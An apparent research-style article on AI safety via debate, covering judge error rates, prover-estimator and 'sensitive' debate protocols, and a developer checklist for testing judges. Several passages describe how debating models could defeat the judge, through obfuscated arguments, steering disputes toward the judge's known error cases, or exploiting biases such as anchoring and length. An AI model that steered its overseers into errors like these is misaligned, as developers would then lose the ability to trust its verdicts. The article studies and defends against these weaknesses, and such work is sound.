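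As an extra check, the company would use a research paper from the agent only if it passed several separate debates. Suppose the judge accepts 40 percent of bad papers and 88 percent of good ones, as in the invented debate above. If its errors were independent, requiring five passes would let through only 1 percent of bad papers, but only 53 percent of good ones. If the judge made the same mistake about a paper every time, five debates would still let through 40 percent of bad papers. A model tends to repeat its errors when it judges the same paper again, so the actual share of bad papers let through could be much closer to 40 percent than to 1 percent.

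Errors with a shared cause are also a problem when a company combines many results into one conclusion about safety. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that debate has no good way to combine evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

### What the proofs assume about the judge

The safety case relies on prover-estimator debate, a protocol designed to stop a debater from winning with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find. For example, Alice claims that a huge number is prime, splits the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can show with a quick test that the number is not prime, but finding a factor could take more time than any computer has, so he loses if he has to name the faulty range.

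Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's task:

1. Alice divides her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each one is true.
3. Alice picks an estimate that she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.
4. When the claims are small enough, the judge rules on the last one, and Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error.

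If one of ten claims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob can give each a 10 percent chance of being false. Alice then cannot find an estimate that is badly wrong, so she gains little from obfuscation.

An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts do not add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has at most a chance e of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρe of changing. Suppose a claim about a drug depends on what most studies found, and two thirds of them support it. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. Bob can still defeat false arguments that are unstable, but some true arguments will also lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

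Under certain conditions, a trained Alice provably answers correctly on more than 1 − 5ε of questions. Here ε determines how often those conditions can fail. Alice's arguments must be stable, and she must know the answers to their parts, on all but ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is the number of levels in the argument. To guarantee 95 percent accuracy with ρ = 4 and three levels, each condition can fail on no more than about one question in 25,600. The proof treats human judgement as correct by definition, so ε does not account for the judge's errors.

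The definition of stability also gives a rough limit on how far a judge's errors could spread. If the judge's chance of misjudging each of the smallest claims is at most e, applying the definition at each of d levels limits the chance of a wrong conclusion to ρ^d × e. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a 0.1 percent error rate gives a limit of 6.4 percent, and a 1 percent error rate gives 64 percent, which is almost no guarantee. These are worst cases, and small claims should be much easier to judge than whole debates. But most experiments measure verdicts on whole transcripts, so they do not provide e.

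*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the protocol. After Alice divides her claim, Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks one part at random to debate further. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her, she can be wrong about the majority only if at least a quarter of the papers she counts do not support her, so a random pick has at least a one in four chance of exposing her. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single false claim could remove her majority and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so she loses under the rules.

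Honesty is then each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. But Li and colleagues also treat the judge as an oracle, and their protocol may need many debates. With three levels, the chance of exposing a lie can be as low as 1 in 64 per debate, and at that rate Bob would need about 190 debates to be 95 percent sure of finding it. If the judge wrongly rejected 2 percent of true final claims, independently each time, an honest Alice would have only about a 2 percent chance of getting through 190 debates without a loss. Either the judge must almost never reject a true claim, or the rules must allow Alice some losses, which would require even more debates.

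A few wrong verdicts can also lead to many more mistakes when debaters have to learn what the judge accepts. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) construct problems on which the best learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect judge. If the judge gets k debates wrong, any learner can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each attempt, the error rate can instead settle near the share of corrupted answers. A debater sees only verdicts, so it has less information to learn from. Although these problems are specially constructed, they show that a judge with a 1 percent error rate does not guarantee a model with a 1 percent error rate.

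### Errors that debaters can steer towards

There are good reasons to expect systematic errors from human judges. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five weaknesses in human supervision in *AI alignment is a human problem*, including biased judgement, limited attention and the difficulty of verifying work beyond one's expertise. Their workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, gives examples from psychology. An irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer, an initial number can pull their estimates towards it, and people often stop searching once they find an answer that seems good enough. Many people share these tendencies, so adding more judges will not necessarily cancel out the resulting errors.

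UK AISI's post on systematic human error describes a debate protocol that would tolerate some of these errors. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a share ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. One debater, Bob, may overrule the judge on up to that share, so the other, Alice, wins only if her argument would survive any such set of errors. The result holds for debaters with unlimited computing power, but it is less clear what happens with realistic ones.

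The assumption is also harder to test than it looks, because trained debaters influence which questions reach the judge. Suppose a judge is wrong on 1 percent of the questions people normally ask. If debaters learn to steer 30 percent of their disputes towards that 1 percent, the judge will be wrong on 30 percent of the disputes it decides. Developers can see which questions trained debaters produce, so they should measure the judge's errors on those questions.

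One commenter asked how anyone could set ε when the right answers are unknown. Someone replied with two suggestions, giving some questions to larger teams with more time and expertise, or raising ε until debate stops being useful and then lowering it slightly, but conceded that the second method selects for usefulness, not safety. The commenter also pointed out that the rulings relevant to a narrow question might be a tiny share of all possible rulings. Bob could then overrule them all, and a true claim would lose.

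### A checklist for the judge

The following steps bring these measurements and demands together for a developer choosing a judge.

1. Test the judge alone on the kind of question it will face, with the full source if there is one. If its errors are already acceptable, a debate is unnecessary.
2. Decide how many false acceptances and false rejections the intended use can tolerate, and set a limit for each before looking at results.
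3. Have the stronger model defend its own answers, and measure the two errors separately. Reliably detecting a drop in false acceptances from 60 to 40 percent takes about 95 wrong answers per protocol, or 470 questions if the model is right 80 percent of the time.
4. Score the critic's own verdicts against the judge's, and read a sample of the judge's explanations to see whether it checks objections. Elasky and colleagues propose this as an audit before deployment.
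5. Add one critique. Add further rounds or questions only if they reduce one error without pushing the other past its limit.
6. Look for errors that repeat. Swap the order of the arguments, vary their length and insert known flaws. The preregistered human study in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* offers a design for testing biases, in which some people judge ordinary debates and others judge debates where one side exploits anchoring, jargon, a fallacy or sheer length.
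7. If the judge stands in for people, have people judge some of the same transcripts and compare the verdicts one by one.
8. Repeat the tests on arguments from trained debaters and on the questions they steer towards, and continue testing throughout training.
9. Decide who handles doubtful cases. A confidence threshold can send some of them to a person, but it will miss the judge's confident mistakes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites such mistakes as a reason not to let any automated judge have the only say in a consequential decision.
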